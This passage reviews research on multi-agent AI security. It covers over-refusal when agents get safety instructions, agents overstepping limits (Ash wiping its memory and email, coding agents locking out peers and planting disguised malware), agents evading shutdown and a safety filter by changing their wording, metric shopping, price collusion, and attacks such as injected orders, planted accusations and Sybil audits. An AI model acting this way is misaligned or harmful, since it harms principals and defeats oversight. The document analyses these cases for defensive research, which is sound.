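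INFA-Guard's training discourages it from labelling an agent as infected when no neighbour looks suspicious, but Zhou and colleagues do not measure how many false positives remain. Luo and colleagues report that STAR caught more than 70% of attackers, but not how many honest agents it flagged. Long honest answers would be especially likely to be flagged, because a single rejected sentence can be enough to flag an answer. If the checker confidently rejected 3% of true sentences, and its mistakes were independent, it would flag about 26% of honest ten-sentence answers.

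SAIGuard has the most informative figures. In one set of memory-attack tests, it caught 99.0% of malicious messages, and 98.4% of the messages it flagged were malicious. If three in eight messages were malicious, as the set-up suggests, it flagged about 1% of honest ones. This is a good result, but with the same error rates, most flagged messages would be honest if fewer than about 1% of all messages were malicious.

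### From test teams to open deployments

All these results come from simulations, mostly of small teams in which 37.5% or 40% of the agents were attackers. BlindGuard and INFA-Guard also reduced attack success in teams of 20 and 50, but those teams were also answering set questions. Miao and colleagues call for tests in more varied and open settings, and Luo and colleagues say they have not tried STAR in complex real-world applications.

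The choice of model can matter as much as the defence. In Zhou and colleagues' tests without a defence, tool attacks affected 67.5% of agents running GPT-4o-mini but only 14.3% of those running the much larger Qwen3-235B. Prompt injection on common-sense questions, however, affected more of the Qwen3-235B agents (79.3%) than the GPT-4o-mini agents (59.3%). An operator who changes models therefore cannot assume that a defence will work as well, or that a larger model will need it less.

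Open platforms also lack things these defences need. BlindGuard compares answers to a shared question, but agents on an open platform may all be doing different jobs. SAIGuard uses each agent's role, memory and tools, which other owners may keep private. INFA-Guard replaces attackers, but an operator cannot replace an agent that belongs to someone else.

These methods therefore best suit a company that runs its own team of agents and can read all their messages. In an open system, the company could still check the messages that reach its own agents, because it can block or correct an incoming message without controlling the sender.

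## Refusing quietly or warning the others: the simulated chemistry laboratory

The defences in the previous section are separate programs that an operator adds to a team, but the agents can also protect the team themselves. An agent that receives a suspicious order can refuse it and carry on working, or refuse it and warn the other agents. *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné, Kniejski et al., 2025) compared these responses in a simulated chemistry laboratory run by seven agents.

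The laboratory's seven agents must find the best conditions for making a crystalline material. Atlas manages the project, Bohr reviews the literature, Curie models the experiments, Gauss analyses data, Edison designs equipment, Faraday advises on reactions and safety, and Deng writes the code that operates the laboratory's robot.

Once the agents have processed two messages, an attacker sends one of them a prompt meant to make the robot mix chemicals that explode. The attacker picks the target at random from the agents other than Atlas, whose orders carry authority, and Deng, which would probably obey at once without spreading the instruction. The run ends when the laboratory explodes, the agents stop sending messages or they reach a message limit. Peigné and colleagues count every run without an explosion as a success, even if the agents have abandoned their real work.

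### How the order spreads

Compromised agents usually reworded the attacker's prompt instead of copying it, which could make it look more legitimate. In one undefended run, Faraday told Curie to drop everything for an urgent industrial order. Curie told Atlas that it had suspended the current project, and Atlas told Deng to get the robot ready and follow the safety procedures agreed with Faraday. When the order reached Deng, it came from the manager and seemed to have the safety adviser's approval. Deng ran the code and the laboratory exploded.

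In a run with one of the defences in place, a compromised Edison disguised the order as an emergency warning and asked Atlas to alert the whole team. Atlas told Bohr about the emergency but left out the dangerous instruction, and asked for reports of anything unusual. Bohr passed the message on to Edison. The attack failed, but the run shows two weaknesses of warnings. An attacker can imitate one, and agents that do not know who is compromised may send theirs to the attacker.

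### Four defences and two tests

Peigné and colleagues tried two ways of making agents more careful, each in a passive form (refuse) and an active form (refuse and warn):

- **Instructions** are general safety advice in the system prompt. The passive version tells the agent to watch for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model abandon its safety rules. The active version also tells it to alert the other agents.
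- **Vaccines** are false memories of having handled a harmful order safely. In a passive vaccine, the agent remembers an order to flood the laboratory and its own refusal. In an active one, it remembers an order to send the microscopes to an outside address, and remembers telling a colleague about a possible security breach.

None of the defences mentions explosions, so the agents had to apply the lesson to a new kind of attack.

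A team that refuses everything would be safe but useless, so Peigné and colleagues ran a second test. They took 30 agents from undefended runs, each with a history of seven messages, and gave them six unusual but harmless requests under each defence. The table shows averages for five OpenAI models.

| Defence | Runs without an explosion | Harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
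| Passive instructions | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active instructions | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |

### What suspicion costs

Both kinds of instruction nearly halved the number of explosions, but they also made agents refuse many harmless requests. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o accepted 91.7% of harmless requests without a defence, 26.1% with passive instructions and 16.7% with active ones. In that model, the passive vaccine prevented every explosion, as did both kinds of instruction, but it left acceptance unchanged at 91.7%.

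The difference may arise because the instructions tell an agent to be suspicious without showing it how to tell harmful orders from harmless ones, while a vaccine gives it an example of a plainly harmful order. Peigné and colleagues did not test this explanation.

Whether instructions are worth using depends on how much worse an explosion is than a refused request. *TAMAS*, the benchmark of attacks on multi-agent systems, combines a safety score S and a usefulness score U into 2SU/(S + U), which is low if either score is low. Applied to the two columns above, this formula gives 82 for no defence, lower scores for instructions (65 for passive, 72 for active) and higher scores for the vaccines (85 for passive, 89 for active).

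But the formula treats one percentage point of explosions as no worse than one point of refusals. Suppose that 1% of unusual requests are attacks and the rest are harmless. Active instructions prevent an explosion in 11.1% of attacks but cause needless refusals of 26.4% of harmless requests. They are therefore worthwhile if an explosion does more than about 235 times as much harm as a needless refusal ((0.99 × 26.4)/(0.01 × 11.1)). An explosion in a real laboratory easily exceeds that threshold, though a successful attack on a team that writes travel plans probably doesn't. If 10% of unusual requests are attacks, the threshold falls to about 21.

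The instructions seemed to reduce both robustness and acceptance in GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model. Its share of runs without an explosion, the measure of robustness, fell from 86.1% to 72.2% with passive instructions and to 66.7% with active ones. Each percentage is based on only 36 runs, so the drop in robustness could be due to chance.

The acceptance figures come from 180 trials for each model and defence, so the large drop is not a sampling accident. However, the trials used only six requests, and the reporting is inconsistent. An early version of the paper gives a total of 5,400 trials but lists factors that multiply to 4,500. The published version by Peigné and colleagues lists six models instead of five, which brings the total to 5,400, but it reports results for only five.

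Accepting odd requests is also only a rough measure of cooperation, as Peigné and colleagues acknowledge. The test recorded whether an agent followed the request, but not whether an agent that refused also raised a false alarm with its colleagues. False alarms are the main added drawback of an active defence, so the similar acceptance figures for the two vaccines do not show that warning others has no added drawback.

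### Does a warning add anything to a refusal?

A silent refusal stops an order from passing through one agent, but a compromised agent can try the next. Suppose it contacts three colleagues in turn, and each has a 30% chance of obeying. If they refuse silently, there is a 66% chance that at least one obeys. If the first to refuse warns the others and halves their chance of obeying, the chance that at least one obeys falls to 49%. When each colleague has only a 5% chance of obeying, the same warning reduces that chance from 14% to 10%. Warnings should therefore help most in teams whose members are easily misled.

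The laboratory results fit this pattern, but they are weak evidence for it. Adding a warning to the instructions made almost no difference. The laboratory survived 157 of 180 runs with passive instructions and 158 with active ones. With vaccines, it survived 150 runs in the passive version and 162 in the active version. The table breaks these results down by model, with 36 runs in each cell.

| Model | Runs survived, passive vaccine | Runs survived, active vaccine |
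|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 29 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 34 | 33 |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 28 | 35 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 36 | 34 |
| GPT-4o mini | 18 | 31 |

Peigné and colleagues did no significance tests. If the runs were independent, a gap as large as the one between 150 and 162 would arise by chance about 6% of the time. The runs were not fully independent, because each set of 36 used the same 12 prompts three times. GPT-4o mini, which the attacks fooled most often, accounts for the active vaccine's whole advantage. Among the other four models, the laboratory survived 132 of 144 runs with the passive vaccine and 131 with the active one.

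Even in GPT-4o mini, the warning may not explain the whole effect, because the memories differ in other ways. In the active example about the microscopes, the order comes from Atlas, and the agent reasons that someone may have hijacked Atlas and that it should check with others. In the passive example, a human gives the order to flood the laboratory. The active vaccine may therefore work partly by teaching agents that a trusted colleague can be compromised.

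Peigné and colleagues recommend active vaccines for high-risk settings. That advice is reasonable for a team of weak models, but their results do not show that the warnings help a team of stronger models.

The harm a mistaken warning does also depends on its wording. The remembered warning is a request for the colleague to keep working and report anything unusual, and it names no culprit. If it is a false alarm, it wastes a little attention. A warning that names an honest agent could lead others to stop working with that agent, especially if the accusation spreads as warnings do on live agent platforms.

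### Newer models with a hostile colleague

The laboratory's success rates are out of date because all the models were 2024 versions. Nöther, Singla and Radanovic (2025) tested some newer models in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harmful Behaviors*. Their benchmark, BAD-ACTS, has five simulated settings: travel planning, personal assistance, financial journalism, programming and group debate. One agent keeps its ordinary role while trying to get another agent to do something harmful that the first agent cannot do itself, such as deleting a user's files or buying something without permission. The main set contains 238 such actions.

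| Model | Harmful actions obtained |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 40.1% |
| Command-R | 48.6% |
| Mistral | 58.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.4% |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 67.6% |
| Qwen2.5 | 70.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% |
| Llama, 70 billion parameters | 81.7% |

These figures overstate the danger from any single hostile agent, because Nöther and colleagues gave each team member a turn as the adversary and counted an action as obtained if at least one succeeded.

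More capable models were generally more vulnerable. But the adversary always ran on the same model as its colleagues, so a stronger model also made the adversary a better manipulator. The results cannot separate the adversary's skill from its colleagues' vulnerability. An operator who wants to know how well a model copes with unfamiliar hostile agents would have to test each model against the same attacker.

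Qwen3, which reasons at length before answering, did best overall, but its results varied widely by task. The adversary obtained 13.0% of the harmful actions in debates and 94.6% in travel planning, where Qwen3 did worse than any other model.

*TAMAS* appears to contradict these results. It tested ten models, from GPT-4 to Qwen3, in teams of four working in education, law, finance, healthcare and news. In one attack, a malicious agent tried to influence the others using only persuasive language. This attack failed with every model, field and team structure. Other malicious agents caused damage, but *TAMAS* counts a malicious agent's own false output as a successful attack. Many of those cases therefore do not show that an honest agent obeyed.

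The two benchmarks may differ because an agent does not need to be persuaded to follow a routine request. In BAD-ACTS, agents have jobs such as sending messages or making bookings for their colleagues, and a harmful request can look like part of that work. Apparent authority also helps an attacker. When *TAMAS* added to the user's request a false claim that a trusted figure had approved it, the attack succeeded in 82% of cases, on average, in teams whose members chose who would act next. The laboratory attack likewise became more convincing once Atlas repeated it.

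Recognising a harmful request is also not enough to stop an agent from carrying it out. In one *TAMAS* test, an agent flagged an order to delete all quiz records as possibly malicious and then deleted them. None of the laboratory's four defences was meant to make an agent flag a request without refusing it.

The software that organises a team of agents can matter as much as the model. *TAMAS* reports that a small Llama model scored 13.9 out of 100 for safety in one framework where agents take turns, and 91.5 in another. In the safer framework, the model refused more harmful orders without doing less ordinary work. It made 72% of the tool calls needed for harmless tasks, compared with 57% in the other framework.

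None of these tests covers the models of 2026. Anthropic's newer models were better at spotting a lying scout, which suggests they might also be better at resisting a hostile agent. The trend in BAD-ACTS suggests the opposite, so the old percentages are a poor guide to whether current models would do better or worse.

### Leaving the warning to a guardian

Nöther and colleagues also tested adding a "Guardian Agent" that reads the other agents' messages and ends the session if it judges that any agent is hostile, so the defence does not rely on the working agents to raise the alarm. This reduced the success rate of attacks by 63% for Mistral, 55% for the larger Llama model, 30% for Command-R and 27% for GPT-4.1. Based on the rates in the table above, attacks on GPT-4.1 would still succeed about 55% of the time.

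The guardian did not seem to hurt ordinary work. In sessions without an adversary (500 per setting), a language model rated the teams' plans 3.67 out of 5 with the guardian and 3.56 without it, but the difference was not significant. Frequent false alarms would probably have lowered the score, since a session that ends early is unlikely to produce a good plan.

This test is easier than the laboratory one, where agents received harmless but strange requests. A guardian might allow routine work and still stop a session over a strange request. Each such mistake would lose the whole team's work, whereas a mistaken refusal blocks one request. An attacker that only wants to disrupt the team could also provoke the guardian into stopping a session. Giving harmless but strange requests to a team with a guardian would show how often the guardian makes this mistake.

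## Warnings, reputation and false accusation on live agent platforms

The agents in the chemistry laboratory learned from an example warning that went to one colleague and named no culprit. A warning on a platform with a public forum can reach every agent at once and accuse any of them. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes researchers' attacks on such a platform, an internal test system with more than 100 agents.

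Each agent acts for a human principal, and the agents run on OpenAI models ranging from GPT-4o to versions of GPT-5. A timer activates each agent every few minutes. Agents can post in the forum, send private messages, exchange money and trade in a marketplace. They also vote posts and comments up or down, and an agent with a low score loses access to some tools. By the time of the tests, the agents had been talking for weeks and had built up reputations.

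The simplest attack did not use reputation. The researchers sent one agent a message, framed as a game, with instructions to look up its principal's private wallet data, send the data back and forward the instructions to another agent. The message reached all six agents in the test group, and each disclosed its principal's data. The message then kept circulating for over twelve minutes, until the agents reached their action limits, and used more than 100 model calls at the principals' expense.

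### A planted accusation

Another attack used the agents' warnings against an honest agent. The attacker manipulated one agent into posting a false claim that the honest agent was behaving suspiciously, then nudged a few more to upvote the post and add made-up support. As the thread grew, other agents began to treat the claim as credible and spread it.

The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents. Some of the agents invented evidence, including a claim that the accused had been "probing for access permissions". One agent called the thread "a vibes-based witch hunt" and got more downvotes than upvotes. The attacker never posted, so nothing in the thread could be traced to it. The accusing agent's principal had neither written nor approved the post.

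The thread made the agents seem to agree more than they did. The accusing agent wrote 108 of the comments, the other 41 agents wrote fewer than five each on average, and more than half of the agents on the platform did not comment.

Agents normally protect themselves by refusing to deal with bad partners, but here an attacker could turn that refusal against a rival. Agents can lose some of their tools when they are downvoted, so an attacker that steers the votes could disable a rival without contacting it. Microsoft Research does not report whether the accused agent lost any tools or trading partners. The votes may also discourage other agents from defending the accused, since doing so puts their own scores at risk.

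Planted accusations also make honest warnings less useful. In the earlier detector example, 18 of the 67 flagged agents (about 27%) were hostile. If an attacker plants accusations against another 100 honest agents, that share falls to about 11%.

### What a second accuser adds

A second accusation is strong evidence if the accuser made its own observations, but adds nothing if the accuser only repeats the first. The table again assumes that 2% of agents are hostile and that each accuser is as accurate as the earlier detector.

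| Number of accusers | Chance that the accused is hostile, if each judged independently | Chance, if the others copied the first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 27% |
| 2 | 87% | 27% |
| 3 | 99% | 27% |

Asking each accuser what it had seen for itself would not have been enough here, because some agents made up their observations. Message records would be better evidence, since they could show whether the accused had ever asked for access.

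Even honest testimony can point to the wrong agent. In another test, the attacker told an agent to act as an "onboarding buddy" to a second agent and report back. The first agent wrote its own friendly questionnaire instead of forwarding the attacker's message. Over five messages, the second agent revealed its principal's disability accommodation, medical schedule, preferred pharmacy and emergency contact, and the first agent passed them on to the attacker.

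The victim had dealt only with the go-between, so it could not have known about the attacker. If it had warned others, it would have accused the go-between, which had been compromised. Cutting off the go-between would have stopped one leak, but the attacker could have recruited another with a single message.

### When checking is the trap

An agent that doubts a request can ask others to confirm it. The researchers exploited this with three Sybil identities, which had official-sounding names and required only standard registration. Each contacted the victim about the same invented audit and named the other two as auditors who could confirm it, so an agent that followed up with them was still asking the attacker. The researchers varied the wording and timing to make the messages look unrelated.

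Many agents complied. One, which received all three messages within eight seconds, reported on its private conversations. It named five agents it had exchanged messages with, summarised each thread and gave times and message counts. Another worked through a checklist and disclosed its past interactions. A third ran a function that added the attacker's text to its own system prompt.

Some agents resisted, and one replied that "a chorus is not a credential". Microsoft Research does not report how many agents complied or resisted, so the test shows that the attack can work but not how often.

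Checking is useful only if a false claim can fail the check. In the earlier example with a 30% chance of a lie, a reliable check was worth 7 and believing the claim without checking was worth −2. If the sender chooses who confirms the claim, a false claim always passes. An agent that trusts the result then gets −2, minus the effort of checking, and would do better to ignore the message.

To check reliably, the agent has to ask someone the sender did not suggest, such as its own principal or the platform's operator. The victims' principals did not know that their agents had disclosed anything. Contacting a principal is also risky, because an attacker can use an agent to deceive the person it works for. Some agents on the platform forwarded fabricated security alerts to their principals, so false warnings reached people the attacker had never contacted.

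### How caution spread

A few agents became more careful without being told to. One had only a generic instruction to protect its principal's private data, but began posting frequent warnings about suspicious content. Another turned the forum's discussion of the attacks into a privacy manifesto, which became a top post. Other agents later used similar language when they refused attacks that had worked before. New agents adopted the same norms before they encountered the attacks.

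The echoed language suggests that the manifesto played a part in the refusals, but Microsoft Research describes no comparison group of agents that could not see it and gives no refusal rates from before and after the post. Some agents may have become more careful because they remembered earlier attacks or had read other warnings.

A fair test would show the manifesto to half of a group of new agents and then send the same attacks to all of them. It should also include unusual but harmless requests, because general safety instructions made agents in the chemistry laboratory refuse many such requests. A popular manifesto could have the same effect on a whole platform.

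The manifesto and the smear spread in much the same way, with a popular post shaping what other agents wrote. A general rule is still safer to spread than an accusation, because an agent can judge the rule without knowing who is guilty. If a rule against sharing a principal's data is too strict, it prevents some useful exchanges but doesn't damage any honest agent's reputation.

Bad norms can spread too. The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes an experiment in which Google DeepMind set 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro to work on 71 mathematics problems. The agents' system prompt forbade cheating, but some learned to cheat and cheating suddenly spread to others. Some of the remaining agents tried to counter it but lacked the tools to stop it. An agent can follow a norm of refusing suspicious requests on its own, but it needs some power over a peer to stop that peer from cheating.

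### Agents that ignored their own warnings

The start-up Emergence AI attacked eight simulated towns, each with ten agents that earned and spent money, voted on laws and kept long-term memories. *Emergence World (2026)*, which describes the company's simulation platform, explains that such attacks can show whether an individual agent resists, whether a compromise spreads, and how a population detects it and recovers.

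Most of the towns ran for 16 days, Inc. Russia reports. In seven of them, all the agents used the same model, and the eighth had a mixture. The town running Grok 4.3 collapsed on the fourth day after its agents ran out of energy, so only seven towns faced the attacks. Qubit's *Több AI-ágenst összezártak egy szimulált városban, mire azok felgyújtották a bankot* (2026) describes the three attacks:

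- **Phishing, from day 4.** Messages offered free credits to agents that ran some ready-made code. The first came from an unknown sender and the second appeared to come from a resident, and both linked to an outside page. The third contained the code itself.
- **A false memo, on day 10.** It appeared to come from the town hall and claimed that human lawmakers were planning to shut down leading AI systems, including the town and its residents.
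- **A search tool, on day 13.** It let agents read one another's private diaries and notes, and the researchers openly told them that it came from a hack.

No town withstood all three. Agents recognised the danger and warned others in every town that faced the phishing messages. But Techno-Science reports that some agents warned their neighbours and then continued to interact with the dangerous content. Some also saved malicious instructions in their long-term memory, in several cases as useful technical information. About 46 hours after the attack ended, one agent tried the malicious link again.

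An agent may therefore need to act on its own warning by deleting or marking the content it stored. If it saves a link in one note and the warning in another, a later search of its memory may return only the link. Isolating the sender would not have prevented the visit 46 hours later, because the agent already had the address. A test that ended with the attack would also have missed the visit.

The memo was a false warning, and in every town some agents acted on it or passed it on before checking. Within 78 minutes, the agents in the Gemini town passed a law to preserve their legacy. Over the next five days they approved several constitutional amendments, including one that abolished the central bank. Each amendment needed the support of at least 70% of the living agents. There was no matching town without the memo, so some of these changes might have happened anyway.

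Corrections came more slowly. Several agents in the DeepSeek town checked the claim and published a correction after 2 hours and 45 minutes, but the false version kept circulating. The Claude agents took two days to publish a correction, and by then they had built a wider story around the invented threat.

An agent's reputation in one setting may be a poor guide to its behaviour in another. Some agents that had committed dozens or even hundreds of harmful or unwanted acts a day in Emergence AI's single-model towns almost stopped in the town with mixed models. Emergence AI ran each version of the town only once, so these results show that this can happen but not how often.

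### Agents under pressure from people

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira et al., 2026) looks more closely at how individual agents respond to manipulation. Twenty AI researchers interacted with six agents over two weeks, and many tried to deceive or break them. Shapira et al. count ten security vulnerabilities and six safety behaviours, but they looked for examples of failure and did not measure how common failures were. The manipulators were also people rather than other agents.

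One agent, Ash, refused a researcher's repeated requests for sensitive information about other users and said that such requests should go to its owner, Chris. The researcher then changed their display name to "Chris". Ash noticed that the account's user ID had not changed and refused again.

The researcher then opened a private channel under the same false name. Ash could not see the earlier conversation, in which it had correctly been suspicious, and accepted the researcher as its owner. It deleted the files that held its memory, tool settings and personality, and handed over administrative access. The study suggests storing the owner's permanent user ID in the agent's instructions so the agent can check it in every channel.

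Ash did worse against a researcher who made it feel at fault, though the complaint was fair at first. Ash had published a post that named six researchers without their consent, and one of them, Alex, objected. Ash offered to remove the name, which would have been a proportionate remedy. Alex dismissed this and kept asking for more:

- Ash deleted the researchers' names, email addresses and research descriptions from its memory files.
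- It refused to reveal its whole memory file, but showed the changes it had made.
- It offered to delete the file, then withdrew the offer as disproportionate.
- It agreed to leave the server, and stopped helping people who had nothing to do with the dispute.

A larger demand followed each concession. Ash finally refused when Alex offered to forgive it if it deleted the whole memory file, and it kept refusing even when another agent argued for deletion.

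Ash also had no practical way to leave. It announced more than a dozen times that it had finished responding, but it still replied whenever someone new addressed it, and only an administrator could remove it from the server. An hour of bargaining achieved less than a message to the owner would have. The dispute ended when Chris told Ash that the server was Ash's own and that it could stay.

### Protecting a secret at any cost

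An agent protecting information can also do damage when nobody is attacking that information. A researcher gave Ash a fictional password, asked it to keep the password secret, and later asked it to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it proposed resetting its whole email account, which it called the "nuclear" option, and did so after the researcher approved twice.

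The reset removed the email setup from Ash's own machine, so Ash lost access to its mail and Chris had to reinstall the system by hand. The email was still in the online mailbox after the reset. Ash could have asked the researcher to change the password, which would have protected the secret without damaging anything. It could also have asked Chris before doing something that affected his property.

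Ash then described the episode on Moltbook, the social platform for agents. An agent from outside the study added Ash to a list of "arrests" for credential theft. Ash had acted without its owner's permission, so the charge had some basis, but Ash had not stolen the password. The accusation arose without an attacker planting it. The other agent had apparently relied on a public account of events, without knowing that the password's owner had asked for the deletion.

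### Conversations without an end

Some attacks work simply by keeping an agent talking. A researcher told Ash and another agent, Flux, to reply to each other's messages with their thoughts and a further question. They continued for about an hour before stopping the scheduled jobs that kept the exchange going. During that time, they designed a protocol for working together without being asked. Flux also set up a background job to check indefinitely for new messages from Ash, which could have kept using resources after the conversation ended.

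The person who started the exchange caused the problem. Neither agent was hostile, so neither had a malicious peer to identify. A message limit would have ended the exchange without either agent having to recognise an attack.

The researchers set up this test after a false alarm. Ash and Flux had seemed stuck in an endless exchange, and their owner had panicked and shut Flux down. In fact, a user had been prompting them to continue every few messages.

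## Mistaking a conflict for an attack: three coding agents on one server

The owner of Ash and Flux mistook a harmless exchange for a runaway one and shut an agent down. Agents can misjudge one another in the same way, and they do more damage if they can disable their peers. Anthropic set up such a situation in its August 2026 study of multi-agent systems, which also included the test with the lying scout.

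In each episode, three copies of one Claude model worked on separate virtual machines (simulated computers). A fourth machine ran a Python program that one copy had instructions to convert to Rust, another to Go and the third to TypeScript. At first, none of the three knew that the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model and observed each for four hours.

### From interference to sabotage

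Only one version of the program could be live at a time, so the agents interfered with one another just by following their instructions. With every model Anthropic tested, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts, repeatedly shut down one another's processes, and planted malicious code disguised as another agent's, some of which Anthropic describes as self-replicating malware. The disguises made it harder to tell which agent had done what, so an agent could easily have retaliated against the wrong peer.

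The evidence didn't justify assuming hostility. Suppose that 2% of the agents on a server are hostile, that 10% are honest but have conflicting orders, and that both kinds overwrite an agent's work. The chance that an overwrite came from a hostile agent is then 2 in 12, or about 17%. A second or third overwrite doesn't raise this figure, because an honest agent with conflicting orders also keeps trying. Retaliating makes the two kinds harder to tell apart, because an honest agent that defends itself looks much like an attacker.

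Misread intent does not explain all the sabotage. One Mythos Preview agent considered revoking the other agents' access and noted that this was "potentially harmful to real colleagues". It weighed that harm against an endless fight that would make the live system unusable. An agent may therefore consider locking out its rivals even when it suspects they are honest.

Anthropic says behaviour in real deployments inspired the experiment. The blog post *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026) objects that Anthropic cites no specific case, and that the researchers supplied the contradictory orders and the administrator rights that made lockouts possible. The results therefore do not show how often such conflicts happen in ordinary use.

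Conflicts between agents sometimes happen by accident. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5, as quoted on Hacker News, describes agents that were solving mathematics problems when a faulty set-up put some of them in the same folder, with shared files and usage limits. Many of them shut down the agents they shared resources with and disguised themselves to avoid being shut down too. Some wrongly thought that a safety filter had stopped them because of words in their reasoning, so they changed their vocabulary.

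Agents can also damage one another's work when their goals don't conflict. Anthropic engineers had Claude agents work on compiling the Linux kernel. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes. In another experiment from the August study, agents that couldn't communicate managed job queues on a system with limited capacity. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117. An agent that saw only these requests could reasonably have mistaken them for an attack.

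### How the episodes ended

Anthropic sorted the episodes by how the conflict ended:

| Ending | What happened | What it meant for the principals |
|---|---|---|
| Force | One agent locked the others out | One got its language, and the others had no say |
| Passivity | All but one agent refused to take part | The remaining agent could carry out its orders |
| Truce | All the agents agreed on a way to end the conflict | It depended on the terms |
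| No settlement | The conflict was still going after four hours | Nobody had a stable result |

About 118 of 120 Mythos 5 episodes (98%) ended in a truce. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, two older models, ended by force or never settled. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours.

The 98% measures only how the episodes ended. Anthropic counted some Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 episodes as truces even though one agent had won by force and later reversed what it had done. A locked-out agent that regains access has still lost working time, and the sabotage may have done permanent damage. Anthropic concludes that models that are better at carrying out tasks are not necessarily better at coordinating and can resort to force more quickly.

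Anthropic suspects that Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 kept escalating because they did not consider what the other agents were trying to do. A simple test would be to tell half the groups at the start that other agents might be working on the same program under different orders. If misread intent is the main cause, those groups should commit much less sabotage. If they commit just as much, the more likely cause is excessive persistence in carrying out orders.

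The successful truces began when agents worked out that the others had conflicting orders and were not hostile. In many of them, agents apologised in text files or in the notes that accompany changes to code. They removed their malicious code, explained the conflict and asked for a human to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had acted with integrity and that it had "behaved badly with the cloaked daemon", a background program it had disguised.

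The agents had no dedicated messaging channel, but these notes show that they could communicate through shared files. An agent could have left a question there before retaliating. In TechRadar's *Why are ‘paranoid’ Claude agents launching a turf war*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says that a human developer would have messaged a colleague, and that conflict at machine speed has no cooling-off period. He also says that the agents did not report their malicious actions to operators, but this cannot be true of the episodes in which they documented the conflict and asked for help.

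### Whether a truce is a success

In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents settled the conflict by agreeing to compare the program's performance in each language and keep the best version. In Anthropic's example, the agent assigned to Rust proposed an objective test because it expected Rust to win. It called the idea "self-serving but genuinely principled" and looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust, while reminding itself not to be seen as "metric shopping". The Go and TypeScript agents lost, gave up the program gracefully and abandoned their orders.

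*The Agents Called a Truce* argues that the truce succeeded but the delegation failed, because two of the three users lost what they had asked for. This is a little too harsh, since if the program could run in only one language, at least two users were going to be disappointed whatever the agents did. The contest also stopped the sabotage and left a working program, which is better than most of the older models' outcomes.

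But the agents had no authority to choose which users to disappoint, and they chose by a standard that none of the users had set. Suppose the Rust version runs fastest but is worth only 4 points to its user, while the Go version is worth 10 to a user whose staff know only Go. Rust would win a speed test, but a manager who knew both users would pick Go. The Rust agent also influenced the measures, which makes the result even less trustworthy, even if every measurement was made honestly.

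A truce serves the principals better if it stops the fighting, keeps a copy of each version and lets the principals choose between them. If nobody answers and the program has to keep running, the agents may need a temporary arrangement, but they should report it and make it easy to reverse. Anthropic counts both a request for human help and a private bargain among the agents as a truce, and doesn't report how many there were of each. The 98% figure therefore doesn't show how often the agents served their principals well.

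Agents that cooperate can also harm outsiders, as when sellers avoid a price war at buyers' expense. In the same study, Anthropic had three to eight agents sell identical goods, each trying to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without a direct channel, they still matched prices to the penny by watching a public listings board.

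### When giving up is prudent

An agent that stops fighting prevents further damage but leaves its principal's job undone. Suppose that moving the program is worth 10 to each principal and that a long fight does 6 worth of harm to each of them through outages and repairs. Three equally capable agents each have a one-in-three chance of winning, so fighting is worth 10/3 − 6, or about −2.7, to each principal. Quitting is worth 0, so it is better than fighting to the end.

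However, if the other two agents quit first, the one that stays gets the full 10. Each agent therefore has a reason to hold out, and a rival can win just by persisting against an agent it knows will always give way. Asking the principals to pick a language avoids this problem. If each language is equally likely to be picked, asking is worth about 3.3 to each principal, because it gives them the same chance of success as fighting does, without the damage.

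Whether passivity is prudent therefore depends on what the agent does after it stops. If it tells its principal what happened and leaves its work usable, the principal can settle the dispute or reassign the job. If it stops without telling the principal, the principal may think the work is still under way. Anthropic's category depends only on whether agents refused to take part, so it could include both kinds of agent.

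### How one mistake becomes a feud

Game theory has a simpler example of mistaken retaliation. When one of two tit-for-tat players misreads a move, the two begin taking turns retaliating against each other. According to lecture notes from the University of Helsinki (2011), this cycle lasts at least until one of the players makes another mistake.

Generous Tit-for-Tat breaks the cycle by sometimes forgiving. It plays like ordinary tit-for-tat, except that after a defection it still cooperates with some probability, which the documentation for EGTtools, a software library for evolutionary game theory, gives as

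min(1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)).

With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the two expressions equal 1/3 and 1/2, so the strategy forgives one defection in three.

Each expression sets a limit on how forgiving an agent can be before a partner gains by exploiting it:

- **1 − (T − R)/(R − S)** deters a single defection. The partner gains 2 by defecting on a cooperator. If it returns to cooperation in the next round, it loses 3 whenever the agent retaliates, which happens two times in three. The expected loss is also 2, so the defection gains nothing.
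- **(R − P)/(T − P)** deters constant defection. A partner that always defects earns 5 when the agent forgives and 1 when it doesn't. If the agent forgave half the time, the defector would average 3, as much as a cooperator. With forgiveness at 1/3, it averages only 2.33.

Forgiveness greatly reduces the loss from a mistake. If one of two generous players misreads a move, they go through an average of two rounds, with one player defecting in each, before both cooperate again. Each of those rounds lowers their joint payoff from 6 to 5, so they lose an average of 2 points in total. Two ordinary tit-for-tat players lose 1 point every round for as long as the cycle of retaliation lasts. If only one player is generous, the cycle still ends, but it takes four or five rounds on average.

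A generous player does worse against a persistent defector, averaging 0.67 per round compared with 1 for ordinary tit-for-tat. But if a feud has started with an honest partner, a generous player soon gets back to 3 per round, while ordinary tit-for-tat keeps retaliating and averages 2.5. In a long game with no further errors, generosity is therefore better if the partner is less than 60% likely to be a persistent defector.

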